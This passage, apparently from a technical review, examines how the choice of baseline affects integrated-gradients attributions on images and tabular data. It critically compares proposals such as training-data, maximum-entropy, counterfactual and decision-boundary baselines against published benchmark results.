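The problem with this conjecture is that the network is already trained when the noise is added. Suppose two neighbouring pixels are always equal in the training data, and the network has learned to use only the left one, with f(x) = x₁. The gradient with respect to the right pixel is zero for every input, so the right pixel gets no credit under any distribution of base-points, whether or not the noise is independent across pixels. Noise can show how the network responds to each pixel separately, but it cannot make the network use a pixel it ignores. The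 gradient-shattering explanation, that averaging cancels erratic gradients, does not require the network to change. One could test the two explanations by adding equally strong noise that is correlated between neighbouring pixels. If independence is the cause, the maps should be rougher than with independent noise.

Erion and colleagues made the maps visibly smoother by changing the network. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on differences between the attributions of neighbouring pixels. The network also became more robust to noise, but its accuracy on clean test images fell from 93% to 85%.

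## The case for taking the base-point from data or from a neutral prediction

Drawing more base-points cannot fix a badly chosen distribution, so some researchers want to replace the distribution. They also object to the zero base-point. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* argues that people choose black images and noise because these look empty to people, but that a base-point needs to be uninformative for the network. A black image, for example, is informative for a classifier that separates black images from white ones.

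Zero, uniform and Gaussian base-points are constructed without the training data or the network's output. Critics would build the base-point from one or the other. Their complaint about the three common choices is slightly unfair, because a careful user does check the network's score for a black or noisy image.

### Training examples as base-points

Erion and colleagues drew the base-points for expected gradients from the training data, so the attributions add up to the network's output for an input minus its average output on those data. If a network predicts a 30% risk for one patient and 10% on average, the attributions divide the difference of 20 percentage points and so explain why this patient's predicted risk is above average.

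Training examples also contain realistic combinations of values, which independent noise does not. Suppose the two-pixel edge detector f(x₁, x₂) = (1 − x₁) · x₂ has training data in which neighbouring pixels usually match. 45% of the images are all black, 45% are all white, and the two kinds of edge make up 5% each. For the input (0, 1), a black base-point gives the dark pixel an attribution of 0 and the bright pixel 1, while a white one gives them 1 and 0. The reversed edge (1, 0) gives each pixel ½, and an image identical to the input gives each 0. On average, each pixel receives 0.475. Uniform noise gave each only 0.375, despite having the same average brightness, because noise often contains weak edges and these training images seldom do.

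Drawing base-points from the training data also reduces blindness. Some training digits have ink where a 3 is blank, so the blank space that distinguishes a 3 from an 8 can receive credit. In a linear model, a feature equal to its training average still gets no credit, but this is appropriate because an average value cannot explain why the output differs from the average.

However, only the ends of the path are real examples. The midpoint between a photograph of a goldfinch and one of a truck looks like a double exposure. Geiger and colleagues raise this objection for medical scans, where a path from another patient's scan passes through anatomy that no patient has. They consider the problem worst when the disease is a subtle change to normal tissue.

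### Which training examples?

In *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023), Yang, Akhtar and colleagues object that base-points from the whole training set give too much credit to the background. They support this with example maps but do not measure the background's share. The effect is plausible, because when a photograph is compared with unrelated ones, the backgrounds differ as much as the objects do. But crediting the background is a mistake only if the network does not use it. If a network recognises ships partly by the water around them, the water should get some credit.

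Their remedy is to compare the input with training images that the network treats similarly:

1. Run the network on the training images and record its raw scores for all labels.
2. Sort these lists of scores into a few clusters, nine for one network and seven for the other.
3. Find the cluster that the input belongs to, and divide it into smaller clusters.
4. Use the image nearest the centre of each small cluster as a base-point, and weight it by the size of that cluster.

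The argument for nearby base-points uses a function of two variables that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when neither variable exceeds 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both do. From a zero base-point, integrated gradients gives the input (1.5, 1.5) attributions of 2.5 and 3.5, and the input (4, 4) attributions of 10 and 6. Yang and colleagues call these attributions misleading, because x₁ has three times the weight of x₂ at both inputs. A base-point just below the input, inside the same linear zone, gives attributions in the ratio 3 to 1 for both inputs.

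This example does not convince us. With the zero base-point, the attributions account for the whole rise from 0, and x₂ contributed more to the first part of that rise. With the nearby base-point, they account for only a tiny rise, which is the weakness of the Gaussian base-point with a small σ. The ratio is also 3 to 1 only if both variables move equally far. From (1.4, 1.1), which lies in the same zone, the attributions for (1.5, 1.5) are 0.3 and 0.4, so x₂ again gets the larger share.

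The method is less local in practice than in theory. With nine clusters for the 1,000 ImageNet labels, each cluster covers more than a hundred labels on average, so most base-points probably show a different kind of object from the input. The map then explains why the network's output for the input differs from its average output for broadly similar images. That comparison is sensible, but the argument about linear zones does not support it.

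Yang and colleagues tested the method on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with 20 gradients per map. The deletion test replaces the highest-ranked pixels with a fill-in value and measures how fast the output falls. The insertion test puts the highest-ranked pixels back and measures how fast the output recovers. On insertion, where higher is better, local base-points scored 0.487 on VGG-16 and 0.547 on ResNet-34, compared with 0.443 and 0.526 for base-points from the whole training set and 0.425 and 0.489 for a black base-point. On deletion, where lower is better, local base-points were hardly better than those from the whole training set, scoring 0.175 against 0.180 on VGG-16 and 0.257 against 0.259 on ResNet-34.

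The paper says that its method consistently outperforms all the others, but in its table the plain gradient has a deletion score of 0.175 on ResNet-34, far better than the method's 0.257. In the same column, the black base-point scores 0.425, worse than a random map at 0.356, so the column may contain a misprint.

Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Weighted Integrated Gradients for Feature Attribution*, keep a mixed set of base-points but weight them unequally. For each image, they draw five to ten base-points and compute a separate map from each. For each map, they then mask pixels, starting with the highest-ranked, until the network's output has fallen to half. If this takes D pixels, the base-point gets a weight proportional to 1/D, so it counts for more if its map ranks the important pixels near the top.

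They compared this with equal weights on six networks. The area under the deletion curve fell by 24% to 35%, for example from 0.045 to 0.029 on ResNet50. Some improvement was inevitable, though, because the weights are higher for maps that do well when their top pixels are masked, which is also what the deletion test measures. The overlap between the top pixels and outlines of the object is better evidence because it played no part in the weighting. It rose from 0.390 to 0.447 on ResNet50 and from 0.427 to 0.457 on VGG19. The VGG19 gain is 7%, although the paper reports it as 15.34%.

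Weighting also brings back the problem it is meant to solve, because the user has to choose a "neutral" value for masked pixels before the method can rank the base-points. The quick search for D assumes that the output only falls as more pixels are masked, but blacking out parts of the "reflex camera" photograph raised its score. The weights also differ from image to image, so the average output against which each prediction is explained differs too.

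Tran and colleagues say that dropping the worst base-points saves 40% to 50% of the computation. It is hard to see how, since scoring a base-point requires its complete attribution map, and the gradients for that map take most of the computation.

### A base-point with a neutral prediction

The other proposal ignores the training data and looks at the network's output. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, which dates from 2022, defines the base-point as the input about which the network is least certain:

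x′ = argmaxₓ H(softmax(f(x))), where H(p) = −Σ p_c log p_c

Here f(x) is the list of raw scores, p_c is the probability of label c, and H is the entropy. Entropy is highest when all labels are equally likely, for example 10% each with ten labels. The search for such an input starts from some image and repeatedly changes its pixels in the direction that raises the entropy. One search per network is enough, because the same base-point can be used for every input.

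The paper first tried this on small artificial tables where the columns that decided the label were known. It trained a network to 100% accuracy, tried every constant base-point in the valid range and compared the attributions with those columns. The best base-points lay close to the entropy peak. For MNIST digits the correct attributions are not known, so the paper used a weighted vote of 17 explanation methods instead. The best constant base-points again followed the entropy peak, though more loosely.

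This also suggests why zero often works. In some of the MNIST networks, the entropy happened to peak near zero. The paper had rescaled the pixels to run from −0.42 to 2.82, so zero was dark grey, not black. In two other networks, the peak lay elsewhere, and the best base-point moved towards it.

The paper then compares base-points using its own deletion test, which fills in removed pixels from the maximum-entropy base-point and measures how much the network's uncertainty grows. The table gives average scores (higher is better) on 10,000 MNIST digits for two networks and on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs for a third.

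| Base-point | MNIST, fully connected | MNIST, convolutional | CIFAR-10, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random map) | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0.322 |
| Zero | 0.272 | 0.531 | 0.383 |
| Black | 0.250 | 0.504 | 0.381 |
| Uniform noise | 0.210 | 0.471 | 0.447 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.274 | 0.493 | 0.451 |
| Maximum entropy, one value for all pixels | 0.277 | 0.542 | 0.390 |
| Maximum entropy, each pixel free | 0.321 | 0.511 | 0.445 |

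None of the three common base-points scores best on every network. Zero scores higher than uniform noise on both MNIST networks but lower on CIFAR-10, where it is not far above a random map. Gaussian noise scores best on CIFAR-10, but the paper describes noise as either replacing the input or being added to it, so this may not be the Gaussian base-point centred on the input. A maximum-entropy base-point scores best on both MNIST networks, though only narrowly on the convolutional one. On CIFAR-10, both versions of the maximum-entropy base-point score below both kinds of noise, even though the test favours them by using their own pixel values as the fill-in.

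### Many inputs are neutral

Usually a whole surface of inputs has the highest entropy, although the formula refers to only one. Making 1,000 labels equally likely imposes 999 conditions on the 150,528 numbers in a 224 × 224-pixel photograph, because the last probability follows from the others. If any image meets these conditions, it typically belongs to a level set (a set of inputs that share an output) with 149,529 dimensions.

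The two-pixel detector outputs 0 wherever x₁ = 1 or x₂ = 0, which is two sides of a square. Suppose the base-point moves from the black image (0, 0) along the bottom side to (1, 0), and then up to the white image (1, 1). For the input (0, 1), the dark pixel's attribution rises steadily from 0 to ½ on the first side and from ½ to 1 on the second, and the bright pixel gets the rest. These base-points are all perfectly neutral, yet together they produce every possible division of the credit.

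A search therefore returns the first neutral image it reaches, which depends on the starting image and step size, much as a noise image depends on its seed. The search can also end at an adversarial image, like the altered microscope photograph with an elephant score of zero.

A "neutral" prediction can mean a score near zero, equal probabilities for all labels, or the share of each label in the training data. If a disease affects 1% of patients, a prediction of 50% is the most uncertain one, but a doctor would find it alarming rather than see it as an absence of evidence. Attributions from a base-point at 50% would explain why a patient's risk is above or below an even chance, a question few people would ask.

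### A reference in the space of predictions

*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) uses equal probabilities as the reference. It starts at the input, rather than finding a base-point in advance, and gradually changes the input until the prediction is as close to neutral as it can get, collecting gradients along the way.

The first step is to choose a route for the prediction. The probabilities of all labels add up to 1, so their square roots are the coordinates of a point on a sphere of radius 1. The route is the shortest arc on that sphere from the current prediction to equal probabilities. If the network is certain of one label out of 1,000, the arc spans an angle θ of about 88°, and the label's probability should be cos²(αθ) at a fraction α of the way along it. This is 86% after a quarter of the route, 52% halfway and 0.1% at the end.

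The method then changes the image so that its predictions follow the planned arc. At each step it searches for a pixel change that brings the prediction closer to the next point, and limits how far both the prediction and the pixels may move. It also penalises rough, speckled changes to make adversarial images less likely. The attributions are the gradients of the label's raw score, multiplied by the pixel changes and summed along this curved path. They satisfy completeness relative to the image the method reaches, which may not be quite neutral. Shorter steps made the sum more accurate but left the final prediction further from neutral.

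Martino and Tschiatschek compared FRInGe with ten other methods on six ImageNet networks. FRInGe's clearest success was on a version of the insertion test that also measures how well the sizes of the attributions match the changes in confidence, where it had the best average on five of the six networks. On ResNet-18 it scored 0.597, against 0.443 for ordinary integrated gradients and 0.577 for Blur Integrated Gradients.

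On the ordinary deletion test, where lower is better, FRInGe scored 0.130 on ResNet-18 and ordinary integrated gradients scored 0.178, but Blur Integrated Gradients did better than both at 0.096. Martino and Tschiatschek suggest that blur had an advantage because their tests also remove pixels by blurring. Their point is fair, and it applies to any comparison that replaces removed pixels with something resembling one of the base-points.

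These results provide little evidence about neutral references alone, because FRInGe changes the reference and the path at once. Its scores were worse without the smoothing. Its settings were also tuned for each network on a mixture of measures that included insertion and deletion. An experiment that isolated the reference would keep the path and the smoothing the same and vary only the prediction at which the path ends.

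FRInGe makes the choice of reference explicit. A user could aim for a tie between "cat" and "dog" instead of equal probabilities for all labels, and the map would then show what moves the prediction from that tie towards "cat". The method has to solve a system of equations at every step for every image. A variant that only distinguishes the label from all the others combined avoids most of this computation and did better on deletion on five of the six networks.

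### A healthy version of the same patient

If many inputs are neutral, one option is to choose a realistic one close to the input being explained. Geiger and colleagues proposed this for medical images in August 2025. Their base-point is a counterfactual, an artificial image of how the same patient's scan would look without the disease. It must score near zero for the disease, be a plausible scan and differ little from the original. For the oesophagus recordings, the counterfactual contains normal contractions, so the low pressures that indicate disease can receive attribution.

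The method relies on integrated gradients' blindness to pixels that match the base-point. A perfect counterfactual would match the scan everywhere outside the diseased area, so every pixel there would get exactly zero. Real counterfactuals are imperfect, so Geiger and colleagues also prove that the error in the attributions is at most a constant times the base-point's distance from the perfect counterfactual. This bound does not guarantee that the closer of two base-points gives the better map, although quality did decline gradually with distance on artificial data where they knew the true counterfactual.

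They generated counterfactuals in two ways. A variational autoencoder compresses the scan into a short code, adjusts the code until the classifier classifies the patient as healthy, and expands it back into a scan. A diffusion model adds noise to the scan and removes it while steering towards healthy images. The diffusion model does not use the classifier, so its result is less likely to be an adversarial image that merely fools the classifier.

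The tests covered pressure recordings of the oesophagus, chest X-rays and brain scans, each with the diseased area outlined. The table shows the share of total attribution that fell outside the outline, so lower is better. The study did not test Gaussian noise, so the table has no row for it.

| Base-point | Oesophagus | Chest X-ray | Brain scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Uniform noise | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
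| 50 training examples | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 50 healthy training examples | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Counterfactual, autoencoder | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Counterfactual, diffusion | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

Counterfactuals did best on all three datasets, and healthy scans of other patients did not work as well. But even the best base-point left 60% to 85% of the attribution outside the diseased area. On chest X-rays, a simple blurred copy of the image scored 0.87, close to the counterfactuals' score.

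The measure also favours counterfactuals. A good counterfactual differs from the scan mainly inside the outline, so the map will concentrate there whatever the network does. Geiger and colleagues checked for this by scoring the raw difference between scan and counterfactual, which does not involve the network's gradients. Between 87% and 97% of that difference lay outside the outline, so the gradients contributed to the sharper maps.

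It remains unclear whether the classifiers relied only on the outlined areas. Geiger and colleagues took the map from the zero base-point, erased everything outside the outline and ran deletion tests on what was left. If the classifiers depended on the diseased area, removing its pixels first should have lowered the score quickly, but it did not on any of the datasets. They suggest that the classifiers may use information elsewhere in the image, or that the fill-in values may distort the test. If the classifiers do use information elsewhere, a counterfactual base-point could hide the problem. For example, if a network had learned to recognise a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray and the counterfactual left that label unchanged, the map would give the label no credit.

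Requiring the base-point to be close to the input can hide ordinary features too. For the input (0.2, 0.9), the two-pixel detector outputs 0.72. The nearest image with an output of 0 is (1, 0.9), which changes only the dark pixel. The dark pixel therefore receives all of the 0.72 attribution and the bright pixel receives none, although setting the bright pixel to 0 would also reduce the output to 0.

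### What a defender of the simple base-points can answer

The alternatives require more data and computation. Using training examples requires access to the training data, which someone explaining a downloaded network may not have and a hospital may not be allowed to share. Local Path Integration needs a pass over that data for every new network. Counterfactuals need a generative model trained on similar images, which must then produce a new image for each patient. Geiger and colleagues name this extra computation as their main limitation. They tested only scans that showed disease. The counterfactual of a healthy scan is less obvious, since the scan could have shown many different diseases.

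A defender of black can also point out that these methods still leave choices to the user, who must decide which data to draw from, how many clusters to form, where to start the search for a neutral image or how strongly to smooth its path. Choosing well may require knowledge of the field. Martino and Tschiatschek cite the example of particle physicists, who average over background events. An explanation that starts from black is also easier to repeat, because a reader only needs to know that the base-point is black, while repeating a counterfactual requires the same generative model and settings.

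A fixed base-point also makes predictions easier to compare. If two patients' maps start from the same image, their attributions measure changes from the same output. With counterfactuals or weighted base-points, each patient has a separate starting output, so a larger attribution may only mean that the starting output was lower.

Training examples have a further drawback for anyone who wants to explain the network alone. If two hospitals use the same network but each draws base-points from its own patients, their attributions for the same scan will differ. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* raises a similar objection to averages of the training data, asking whether an explanation should be true to the data or to the model. Supporters of training examples can reply that the two hospitals are asking different questions, because their average patients differ.

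The experiments do not establish that the alternatives are better than a zero base-point. Zero scored higher than the free maximum-entropy base-point on the convolutional MNIST network (0.531 to 0.511), and on brain scans it placed less attribution outside the diseased area than base-points drawn from training examples did (0.65 to 0.75). The brain-scan result may be partly because a black base-point assigns no attribution to the black background around the head.

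But convenience and repeatability are no answer to the oesophagus recordings, where a zero base-point withholds credit from the evidence of disease.

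## Zero, uniform and Gaussian base-points on tabular data

Every pixel measures brightness on the same scale, but each column of a table has its own unit, range and meaning, so a base-point needs a separate choice for every column. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, also point out that integrated gradients needs a differentiable model, which rules out the decision-tree methods that are popular for tabular data.

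### A blood sugar of zero

In the blood-sugar example from *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, the network has learned that very low readings are dangerous. If a patient's reading is a fatal 0, the network predicts a high risk because of it. But a zero base-point also sets blood sugar to 0, so integrated gradients gives blood sugar no attribution.

Patients with other readings also get odd explanations. Suppose blood sugar adds ReLU(1 − g/70) to a risk score, where g is the reading in milligrams per decilitre. This term is 1 at a reading of 0, falls steadily to 0 at 70 and stays there. Because the term is separate from the other columns, its attribution is its value at the input minus its value at the base-point.

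| Reading | Risk from blood sugar | Attribution from a base-point of 0 | Attribution from a base-point of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 35 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

With a base-point of 0, a dangerously low reading of 35 appears to lower the risk. This is arithmetically correct, since 35 is safer than 0, but no doctor would compare a patient's reading with 0.

A raw zero can represent a missing value if the hospital's software enters 0 for tests that weren't done. The network may then learn that 0 means "not measured" in that column. Other columns may use a different convention.

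### What scaling does to zero

Most people standardise a table before training a network on it. If the mean blood sugar is 100 and the standard deviation is 25, a reading of 0 becomes −4 and a reading of 100 becomes 0. The library's default base-point of zero is then the average, as with standardised images, and it gives the much more sensible attributions in the last column of the table.

Zero means something different under other kinds of scaling. If the user rescales each column to run from 0 to 1, zero is that column's lowest value in the training data. The base-point then represents a patient with the lowest age, weight and blood sugar in the dataset.

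Changing a feature's unit doesn't change its attribution if zero still represents the same quantity. Measuring income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, for example, divides xᵢ − x′ᵢ by 1,000 and multiplies the gradient by 1,000. Temperature is different because 0 °F is about −18 °C, so the zero base-point is a different temperature for a network that takes Fahrenheit than for an equivalent network that takes Celsius.

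Taking logarithms also changes the path. Halfway between incomes of $10,000 and $1,000,000 is $505,000 on the dollar scale but $100,000 on the logarithmic scale. Integrated gradients can therefore divide credit differently between income and the columns it interacts with, even though both paths start and end at the same incomes.

### An average that never occurs

The average row is not always realistic. If smoking is coded as 0 or 1 and 40% of patients smoke, the average row has a smoking value of 0.4, which no patient can have. Even when every column's average is a possible value, there may be no patient with that combination of values.

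*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem for the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that meteorologists use as a simple model of chaos. Its state is three numbers, x, y and z, which trace a butterfly shape as they change. Higgs and colleagues trained a network to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead.

In raw units, the zero base-point is the state (0, 0, 0), a resting point of the equations that lies off the butterfly. The attributions would therefore explain departures from a state that the system never visits. After standardising, zero is the mean state. Higgs and colleagues use the mean state as their base-point for integrated gradients, but warn that a mean state may never occur either, and that this is common with many variables.

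The equations show that it is true even of Lorenz-63:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Reversing the signs of both x and y leaves the equations unchanged, so over a long run x and y each average 0, while z has a positive average. But if x and y are both 0, the first two equations keep them there and the third makes z shrink towards 0, so a system started in its mean state would settle at the resting point. The mean lies between the wings of the butterfly, and the system never passes through it.

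Whether this distorts the attributions depends on how the network behaves at a state absent from its training data. Higgs and colleagues say that nobody has measured the size of this effect in realistic Earth system models. They suggest physically meaningful alternatives, such as the usual weather for that day of the year or another forecast.

They also review a 2023 experiment by Mamalakis and colleagues, in which a network estimated the global mean temperature from a map of a year's temperatures. Two base-points gave attribution maps that were both correct but explained different things. With a base-point of zero, the attributions explained why the network predicted 15.4 °C instead of 0 °C, and the tropics and subtropics received most of the credit. With the average map of 1850–1880 as the base-point, they explained global warming, that is, why 2022 was warmer than the pre-industrial period,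 and land and the midlatitude oceans stood out.

### Uniform draws and skewed columns

Many columns are far from uniform. Suppose a lender's applicants have incomes from $0 to $1,000,000, and only 5% of them earn $150,000 or more. Then 85% of incomes drawn uniformly from that range are above $150,000.

Suppose the network adds 0.1 to an applicant's score for each $100,000 of income. Because this term is linear, averaging over many uniform draws gives the same attribution as a single base-point of $500,000. An applicant who earns $150,000, more than 95% of the other applicants, then gets an attribution of −0.35 for income. With the average applicant as the base-point, the same income gets +0.09.

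The result also depends on the highest income in the table. If somebody with an income of $10 million applies, the average draw rises to $5 million, and the attribution for the applicant earning $150,000 falls to −4.85, even though neither the network nor that applicant has changed.

One could fix the skew by drawing each column from its own training values. But if the columns are still drawn independently, they can produce impossible rows, such as a retired ten-year-old. If age is uniform between 0 and 100 and years of work between 0 and 50, a quarter of the draws describe someone who has worked for longer than they have lived. Few draws will satisfy every constraint in a table with a dozen of them.

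The attributions for a real applicant are then relative to a row that could not exist. Drawing whole rows from the training data avoids both the skew and impossible base-points, but later points on the path can still be impossible. For example, the midpoint between a ten-year-old pupil and a seventy-year-old pensioner is a forty-year-old coded as half pupil and half pensioner.

### Gaussian noise needs a σ for every column

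A single σ doesn't suit columns in different units. With σ = 20, the noise on average changes a person's age by 16 years and their income by $16. The user can set σ separately for each column, or standardise the table first so that σ = 0.5 means half a standard deviation in every column.

Standardising does not help much with skewed columns. If income has a standard deviation of $50,000, Gaussian noise with half that standard deviation gives somebody who earns $15,000 a negative income in 27% of draws. Clipping would set those incomes to 0. Many columns, such as the number of previous convictions, are also mostly zeros. For a person with no convictions, clipping returns half of the draws to 0, and the column gets no attribution in them, just like a black pixel.

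Gaussian noise also produces invalid counts, such as 1.7 or 2.4 children instead of two. Rounding makes the count valid again, but with σ = 0.3 it restores the original value in 90% of draws, and the column then gets no attribution. A larger σ makes this less likely but moves the row further from the original.

Independent noise also weakens the correlations between columns. If two standardised columns, such as a person's weight and waist size, have a correlation of 0.95, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 0.32. Adding independent noise with σ = 0.5 to each column changes that difference by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.71. Most of the resulting rows combine a weight and a waist size that do not belong together, even though each value alone looks normal. Noise with the same correlations as the data would avoid this, but the user would have to estimate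 those correlations first.

### Categories

Networks usually receive a category in one-hot form, which gives every possible value its own column. The column for the actual value contains 1, and the others contain 0. The table shows the base-points for an employed person in a dataset where 60% of people are employed, 10% are students and 30% are retired.

| Row | Employed | Student | Retired |
|---|---|---|---|
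| Input | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero after standardising | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Uniform, one draw | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.2, one draw | 0.87 | 0.15 | −0.08 |

None of the four base-points is a valid category, because in real data exactly one column contains 1 (*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, 2023). The raw zero row never appears in the training data, and training does not determine the network's output for it, so it is not a reliable way to represent "category unknown".

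Two small linear networks show the consequences. Suppose the first has a constant of 0.1 and weights of 0.3 for employed, 0.1 for student and 0.2 for retired, while the second has a constant of 0.3 and weights of 0.1, −0.1 and 0. Both predict 0.4 for an employed person, 0.2 for a student and 0.3 for a retired person, so they agree on every real row. With a base-point of zeros, being employed gets an attribution of 0.3 in the first network and 0.1 in the second. With a student as the base-point, an employed person's attributions for the three columns add up to 0.2 in both networks.

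A raw zero base-point also gives every inactive category an attribution of zero, as *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) notes. For example, a person gets credit for being employed but never for not being retired. Adding up the columns therefore gives the attribution of the categorical variable as a whole.

*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* describes summing the attributions of a group of columns as a common misconception for Shapley values, a related method that switches features on and off in different orders. The objection does not apply to integrated gradients, which moves all the columns together. The sum is the share of the output's change that comes from the whole group moving along the path.

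The path still runs through values between 0 and 1. According to *T-Explainer* (2024), partial derivatives cannot be properly estimated for one-hot columns, and an important category may wrongly get no credit. A neural network does have a gradient at 0.5, so the software will return a number, but it describes how the network responds to half a category, which no training row contained.

Some people instead number the categories 0, 1, 2 and 3 in a single column. A base-point of 0 is then a valid category, but an arbitrary one, because it is whichever category was listed first.

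### Deletion tests on five tables

Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, compared the common base-points on five tables.

| Dataset | Task | Rows | Columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Activity Recognition | Recognise six activities from motion sensors | 10,299 | 561 |
| Fraud Detection | Detect fraudulent card payments | 50,000 | 30 |
| Communities | Identify places with much violent crime | 1,993 | 100 |
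| Spambase | Detect spam | 4,601 | 57 |
| COMPAS | Predict reoffending | 7,214 | 11 |

They standardised the continuous columns, encoded the categories as numbers and kept 20% of each table for testing. They explained a neural network with one hidden layer using integrated gradients and two other methods that need a base-point, DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP. They used a fourth method, KernelSHAP, to explain a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier. They chose a shallow network because deeper ones tend to cancel out noise in the input, which would have weakened the test.

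Haug and colleagues tried six base-points: a constant, uniform noise, Gaussian noise centred on the row, a sample of training rows, a blurred row, and the valid row furthest from the input. Blurring mixes neighbouring columns, but column order in a table is arbitrary, so they averaged over 1,000 random orders. They left out base-points with a neutral prediction because no open-source code for them existed.

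The deletion test replaced deleted values with random noise and tracked the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that still works when one class is rare.

No base-point was best everywhere. The constant, the blurred row, Gaussian noise and the training sample were competitive on average. The uniform and furthest-row base-points were generally worse, and often did little or no better than a random ranking of the features. On Fraud Detection, all six did equally well. Haug and colleagues show the scores only as curves, so the size of the differences is hard to judge.

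The good result for the constant does not show that raw zeros are safe. If the constant was zero, it represented the average value in each standardised column, not a blood sugar of zero. This would also explain why the blurred row did almost exactly as well, since strong blurring brings every value in a row close to that row's average, which is often near zero after standardising.

Haug and colleagues suggest that uniform noise failed because it doesn't resemble these data closely enough. This fits both the income example and Spambase, where most columns are word frequencies that are zero for most emails, while the uniform draws range up to the highest frequency in the table.

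Their explanation of why Gaussian noise did well is less convincing. They argue that many natural quantities follow a normal distribution, so the noise resembles the data. But they centre the noise on the row being explained, not on the column's average, so the draws do not follow the column's distribution even if it is normal. Gaussian noise may instead have done well because the test only needs a ranking. Even when the attributions add up to almost nothing, as they do for a small σ, ranking them by size can still show which gradients are large. The paper does not state σ, so it is hard to choose between these explanations.

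### A second test with valid categories

*BASED-XAI* (Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues, 2022) criticises that experiment for using base-points borrowed from images, drawing only ten rows when sampling base-points, and using only one kind of value to replace removed features. Bad replacement values can produce rows unlike any in the training data. The score may then fall because the rows are strange, regardless of which features the test removed.

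They ran their own deletion tests on five tabular datasets, two of which, Human Activity Recognition and Spambase, were also in the earlier study. The others covered incomes, German credit applications and artificial data. They added up the attributions of one-hot columns and made sure every fill-in value was a valid category. They also tested three kinds of fill-in value and drew 50 rows for each sampled base-point, which gave almost the same rankings as using all the training data.

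The table gives the area between the curve for each base-point and the curve for a random ranking, so higher is better. The values are averages over all datasets, all fill-in values and three attribution methods, including integrated gradients. "Individual" means a separate ranking for each row, and "overall" means one ranking for the whole dataset.

| Base-point | Individual | Overall |
|---|---|---|
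| Five nearest training rows | 0.037 | 0.087 |
| Median of each column | 0.081 | 0.109 |
| Training rows | 0.195 | 0.111 |
| Training rows of the opposite class | 0.229 | 0.112 |

Training rows did more than twice as well as the median for individual rankings, but hardly any better for overall ones. A study that ranks columns only across a whole dataset could easily miss the base-point's effect.

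The nearest rows did worst, although they are real rows with valid combinations of values. This is evidence against Haug and colleagues' tentative idea that attributions improve the more closely a base-point follows the data. The nearest rows probably did worst because a row's nearest neighbours usually get nearly the same prediction, so there is little difference to explain. A Gaussian base-point with a small σ has the same weakness. Hameed and colleagues did not test Gaussian noise, uniform noise or zero, which they consider less meaningful than the median for tables.

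### Background events in particle physics

Physicists who search for new particles naturally compare a rare signal with the background of known processes, because they want to know what distinguishes the two. In *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients*, Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues (2024) simulated about a million collisions. Some produced a pair of hypothetical heavy quarks, and the rest came from ten known processes. They trained a network with two hidden layers to separate the two groups using measurements such as momenta, masses and distances between particles.

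Three arguments have been made against using zeros as the base-point. First, some measurements can never be 0. Second, for an angle between −π and π, 0 is a specific direction rather than missing information. Third, a row of zeros generally does not describe any physical object.

As an alternative, they averaged the attributions over 200 background events, 20 from each process. A second version gave more weight to the more common processes, as the same group had done in *Machine learning-enhanced search for a vectorlike singlet B quark* (2022). They explained 5,000 signal events with each base-point, ranked the measurements by average attribution and trained new networks on only the top k.

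The networks that used the rankings from background events were more accurate than those that used the ranking from zeros, until k reached about 15. They were also more sensitive to the signal. Of the two versions of the average, the weighted one did slightly better. All three rankings put the total transverse momentum first, which makes sense because the hypothetical quarks are very heavy. But physicists would also expect high attributions for the missing energy and for the momentum of the lepton (an electron or a similar particle), and neither was in the top five of the ranking from zeros.

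This supports Bardhan and colleagues' conclusion that background events gave more reasonable attributions, though only for one task. Retraining shows which measurements are useful for finding the signal, but the original network may not have used quite the same ones. Their unweighted average also ranked the masses of the particle jets among the top five, although these masses hardly differ between signal and background. When they removed measurements from the original network instead, they found no clear pattern, mostly because so many measurements overlap.

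### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use zero base-points for tabular data. For example, *Vision-based Deep Learning Analysis of Unordered Biomedical Tabular Datasets* (2026) computes integrated gradients from a vector of zeros.

In *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) recommend a base-point on the decision boundary, where a two-class network gives each class a probability of 50%. They choose one of these points that lies within the data and as close to the input as possible. To find points on the boundary, they move a row towards random training rows of whichever class has the lower probability, taking smaller steps as the probability nears 50%. On artificial data, these base-points gave only positive attributions, while a base-point outside the data gave both positive and negative ones.

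The positive signs follow from the geometry, although Morasso and colleagues treat them as an advantage because a mixture of signs is harder to interpret. A linear example shows why the signs are positive. Suppose a network approves a loan when 3x₁ + x₂ is above 0, where x₁ is standardised income and x₂ is standardised years in the job. One applicant has the values (1, 0) and another has (0, 3), so both score 3. The nearest point on the boundary is (0.1, −0.3) for the first and (−0.9, 2.7) for the second. In both cases income changes by 0.9 and years in the job by 0.3. Multiplying these changes by the weights gives 2.7 and 0.3, so income gets 90% of the attribution and years in the job 10%.

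But the second applicant has an exactly average income, and only the long time in the job raises the score above 0. The average row, (0, 0), also lies on the boundary. Using it as the base-point gives all of the first applicant's credit to income and all of the second's to years in the job. For a linear network, using the nearest boundary point instead gives every applicant the same percentages, which defeats the purpose of explaining individual decisions.

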